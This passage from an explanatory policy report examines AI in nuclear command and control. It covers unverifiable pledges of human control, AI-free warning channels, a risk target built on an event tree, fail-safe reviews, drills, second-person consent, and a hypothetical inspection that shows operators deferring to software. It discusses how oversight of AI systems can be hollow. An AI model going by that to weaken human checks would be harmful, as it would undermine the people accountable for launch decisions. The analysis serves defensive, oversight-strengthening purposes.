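Talks continued the following year but produced no binding rule. At a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, many participants said that humans must make decisions about nuclear use, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported. In November, separate talks on autonomous weapons left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons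 called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Keeping the promise without the judgement

A government could keep most of these pledges while leaving very little to human judgement. Lin writes that even his fully automated chain, in which the leader only approves a recommendation, technically satisfies a promise of human control. He also finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing a warning or recommending targets.

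The promises don't specify when a person has to decide, either. By Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning about responses chosen in advance, a decision made two years before a crisis could count as human control over a launch.

Governments may also mean different things by the same words. Su and colleagues note that human control could mean that a person must approve an action, or only that a person can stop it. They also note that no state has fully spelled out which actions are "critical to informing" a decision. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice.

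The use of AI is growing in the part of the process that most pledges don't cover. In March 2026, the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This doesn't break any of the American pledges as long as people remain involved.

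### Why nobody can check

Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. Satellites can see a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that AI work happens indoors, much of it in civilian companies. Inspectors would have to read the code running on a computer to learn what it does, and a government that wanted to cheat could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Governments would also be reluctant to show a rival their warning software, since the rival could search it for weaknesses. Even if they allowed an inspection, engineers could replace the software soon afterward.

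This problem is worse for some promises than for others. Lin is thinking mainly of AI that could help one side destroy the other's forces, for instance by finding its submarines. Each side has a strong reason to cheat on limits on such AI. But no government wants to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has its own reason to keep its warning system reliable, even if nobody is checking. The danger with warning systems is that a government will misjudge what is reliable, or accept more risk in exchange for speed.

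Governments could also show each other evidence besides code. They could publish which steps require a person, or let foreign observers watch an exercise. Observers can be fooled, but a lie is harder to maintain across training manuals, exercises and hundreds of officers than inside a program.

### A warning that bypasses the AI

Since rivals can't enforce these promises, most of the useful safeguards are those a state would adopt for its own protection. The one with the best evidence is a warning channel free of AI. At least one data line from the satellites and one from the radars would reach officers without passing through any machine-learning software. If the software falsely reported an attack, officers could check the report against this data, as officers did with false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

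The channel would cost money for equipment and for staff who can read it. It would also need a rule for disagreements. If officers could report high confidence in an attack only when both channels showed one, a fault in either could delay a true warning. A country with submarines at sea can accept that delay because the submarines would survive an attack. The need for upkeep is less obvious. After ten years in which the AI had usually been right, a government looking for savings might well cut the older channel, and officers might already have stopped looking at it.

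Disclosing shared components is much cheaper. Engineers would give warning officers and leaders a current list of the sensors, software and training data that two sources share. As the earlier calculation showed, a second alarm adds little confirmation if it shares a fault with the first, and the faulty chip of June 1980 is good evidence that the problem is real. But nobody has tested whether officers under pressure would use such a list. The list would also be valuable to a spy, so very few people beyond those who judge warnings could have access to it.

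### Which jobs to give it

Lin builds his approach on five principles:

- Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control.
- A government should judge AI's risks together with its forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
- International limits on AI in this field are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
- Governments can still reduce the risks of their own AI through self-restraint.
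- AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

He gives security checks as an example of the last one. The American military continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs such as money trouble, alcohol misuse or security violations. Software could flag such cases for a person to review, or help confirm someone's identity from the way they walk.

For the fourth principle, Lin offers six tests of whether a use is lower-risk. He considers it safe to start with predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when parts will fail. The other two columns show his tests applied to harder jobs.

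| Test | Predicting when parts will fail | Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | Not always | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| There is a clear right answer to compare it with | Yes | Mostly | Not for a mass attack |
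| People can carry on without it | Yes | Yes | Only with another source |
| Something can limit the worst result | Yes | Yes | Only if someone can stop the launch |

Lin says the tests measure different things and have no common scale, but also that a use makes more sense the more tests it passes. Counting passes could mislead, because a use that passes five tests might still be able to start a war. For any use that involves warning, it would be safer to require a pass on the tests for review time and for the ability to carry on without the software.

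Limits by function would keep AI out of the jobs where an error does the most damage, but would also give up its benefits there, such as fewer false tracks. The case for these limits rests on reasoning, not trials. The limits can also erode without anyone breaking a rule. For example, if a maintenance program that passes every test reports that a radar is probably faulty, and officers then ignore that radar's readings, the program has become part of the warning system.

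Su and colleagues suggest a narrower limit, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems before anyone puts one into operation. They think the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. Such a ban would be worth having, but it would not prevent bad warnings or advice.

### A number for acceptable risk

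In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose telling governments what result to achieve instead of which safeguards to use. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example, a regulator can require a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a ripcord or an automatic device. By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark for reactors of fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

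Engineers would estimate that risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each chance to catch it. Suppose a program falsely reports a missile attack twice a year. Suppose also that a backup system fails to correct the error 1 time in 100, warning officers then miss it 1 time in 20, senior commanders then miss it 1 time in 50, and the president then orders a launch 1 time in 10.

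Accidental launches per year = 2 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000

This system's risk is 20 times the target. It would meet the target if officers missed only 1 error in 400.

But these chances depend on each other. If the backup has repeated the error, officers may be much more likely to believe it. If they then miss it half the time, the risk is 1 in 50,000. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method struggles with human and organisational factors, which is why reactor regulators still require layers of backup safety systems. Experience can't show that a system meets the target either, because engineers would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be 95 percent confident that it did.

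Defining an accident is also difficult. If a president launches because of a false warning, that is clearly an accident. A launch that followed from a slanted intelligence summary is harder to classify, and a government could meet its target by not counting such cases.

Saltini and Pan say that without a numerical limit, pledges of human control give "little more than an illusion of safety". A limit that nobody can measure could create the same illusion. Event trees are more useful for comparing two designs than for checking one against a limit, because many of the doubtful estimates are the same for both designs. Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify, or too high even at its lowest. They argue that the attempt would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

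### Reviews and drills

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States has conducted one. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear state now needs a review that covers AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she thinks both assumptions may no longer hold.

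Officers had asked for a separate test computer at NORAD, but the Air Force paid for one only after the 1979 alarm. This is a good argument for outside reviews, because an outside team could have given the officers' request more weight. The main drawbacks are that more people learn about weaknesses and that reviews take up the time of the few experts who understand both nuclear operations and AI. The team also has to be independent. Under a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, STRATCOM would help run the risk assessments of AI in its own command system. STRATCOM knows the system best, but its mission depends on the software.

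The same proposal would test operators with the AI when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Instructors could include deliberately wrong advice in these tests, to counter the deference that operators develop when software is nearly always right. The experiment modelled on Petrov gives this idea some support, though its groups were small. These drills take up staff time and can make operators distrust the AI too much. They could also cause a false alarm like the one in 1979, which began when a simulated attack reached the live display, so the wrong advice should appear only on computers with no connection to the warning network.

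A president may see only a narrow menu of options, and Weiner's rule addresses this by requiring the menu to list the option not to launch. The experiments on option menus support the rule, and it would be one of the easiest safeguards to adopt.

### A second person

Under sole authority, an American president who believes a false warning can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Requiring consent from a second official, such as the secretary of defence, would give another person the chance to stop a mistaken order. How much this would help depends on what that person knows. If the second official independently refused half of all mistaken orders, the rule would halve the risk. If both people had heard the same briefing and one had appointed the other, it might hardly reduce the risk. In Ketov's account of the submarine B-59, Arkhipov was useful because he could see signals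 that the captain had not understood.

The evidence for this safeguard is limited, mostly to Arkhipov's case and general knowledge about how groups decide. The workshop described earlier suggests that differences in rank can keep people from voicing doubts. The rule would also change who holds the power to launch, which would be a major legal and political step in the United States.

A practical problem is that the second official may be dead or out of reach. Suppose the chance of reaching any one official in time is 80 percent. If the law let any one of five officials give consent, the chance of reaching at least one would be 99.97 percent, provided the same attack did not cut off all of them. But a president could then keep calling until someone agreed. A fixed order of succession would prevent this, because the president could turn to the next official only if nobody could reach the one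 before.

### Removing the deadline

Ending reliance on launch on warning would help all the other safeguards, because every check needs time. Lin makes the related point, under his second principle, that AI might resolve conflicting sensor reports faster or produce more false ones, but either effect matters less to a country that has no vulnerable missiles to save. The drawback is that an attack could destroy the silo missiles before they launched. The earlier timeline is the best evidence that the United States could bear that loss, since its submarines would fire after the first warheads had landed anyway.

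Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly, and that the United States thinks China may be adopting one. A retired Chinese missile officer has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land.

Neighbouring states have the least time to decide. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. But drills, second signatures and raw data lines would be of little use in 30 seconds, and faster software could still only estimate what the missile carried. With so little time, the only reliable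 safeguard is to decide beforehand to wait for the explosion before responding.

### Would more checks weaken deterrence?

The objection that such safeguards invite attack is weak when the target is a nuclear state itself. Critics argue that an adversary may be tempted to attack if it thinks officials will hesitate or a check will block retaliation. But suppose the attacker could gain 10 and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If added checks cut the chance of retaliation from 99 to 90 percent, the attacker's expected loss falls from 99 to 90, still nine times what it could gain.

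The objection is stronger when a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect an ally, because adversaries already doubt such threats. If an adversary puts the chance of a nuclear response at 12 percent, its expected loss is 12 and it holds back. If a second-person rule lowers that chance to 9 percent, attacking the ally becomes worthwhile. A government could exempt such threats from the rule, but then the rule would not cover a decision to start a nuclear war. It could instead defend the ally better with conventional forces, which is expensive. This calculation also leaves out a benefit of checks, since an adversary that trusts them has less reason to fear a mistaken attack and so less reason to strike first.

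Critics also worry about delay, but the checks need to apply only to the order that nobody can take back. Much of what a state needs to do quickly can be undone. For example, bomber crews can start their engines, and aides can move the president to safety, without anyone's consent.

### Could the human say no?

In a hypothetical case, a government tells an inspector that its new system has a human in the loop at three points. It explains that one program takes in satellite and radar data and gives a confidence level that an attack is under way. A duty officer then has 60 seconds to object before the warning moves on. A language model drafts three responses, and the leader has six minutes to choose one, with the defence minister on the line.

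The inspector works for the same government, as part of a fail-safe review, because no foreigner would get these answers.

| What the inspector asks | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What can the officer see that the program has not processed? | Nothing | The officer has no basis for an objection |
| What happens if the officer does nothing? | The warning moves on | The officer has a veto, and a confused officer will not use it |
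| How many planted false warnings did officers reject last year? | 2 of 20 | Officers almost always defer |
| How many true test warnings did they reject? | None of 20 | They aren't too sceptical |
| What happens to an officer who wrongly rejects a warning? | A disciplinary hearing | Objecting is riskier for the officer than staying silent |
| Do the satellites and radars share software before the main program? | Nobody has checked | Agreement between them may mean little |
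| Is waiting one of the three responses? | No | The leader has to think of it unprompted |
| Can the minister refuse, and on what information? | No, and the minister hears the same briefing | The minister is an adviser, not a check |
| What is lost if the leader waits for the first explosion? | The silo missiles, but not the submarines | The leader can afford to say no |

The government's claim that this system has three humans in the loop is true, but two of them add almost no protection. Only the leader could realistically stop a launch, and the leader would have little reason to doubt the warning.

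The inspector could recommend several changes that don't require a better program. Engineers could give the officer a direct line from the radars and set the system to pass a warning on only if the officer confirms it. Commanders could stop holding hearings over honest mistakes. The briefing could include the option to wait, and the minister could hear directly from the warning officer before advising the leader. The inspector should then repeat the drill with another 20 false warnings and 20 true ones, some of them at the end of a night shift.
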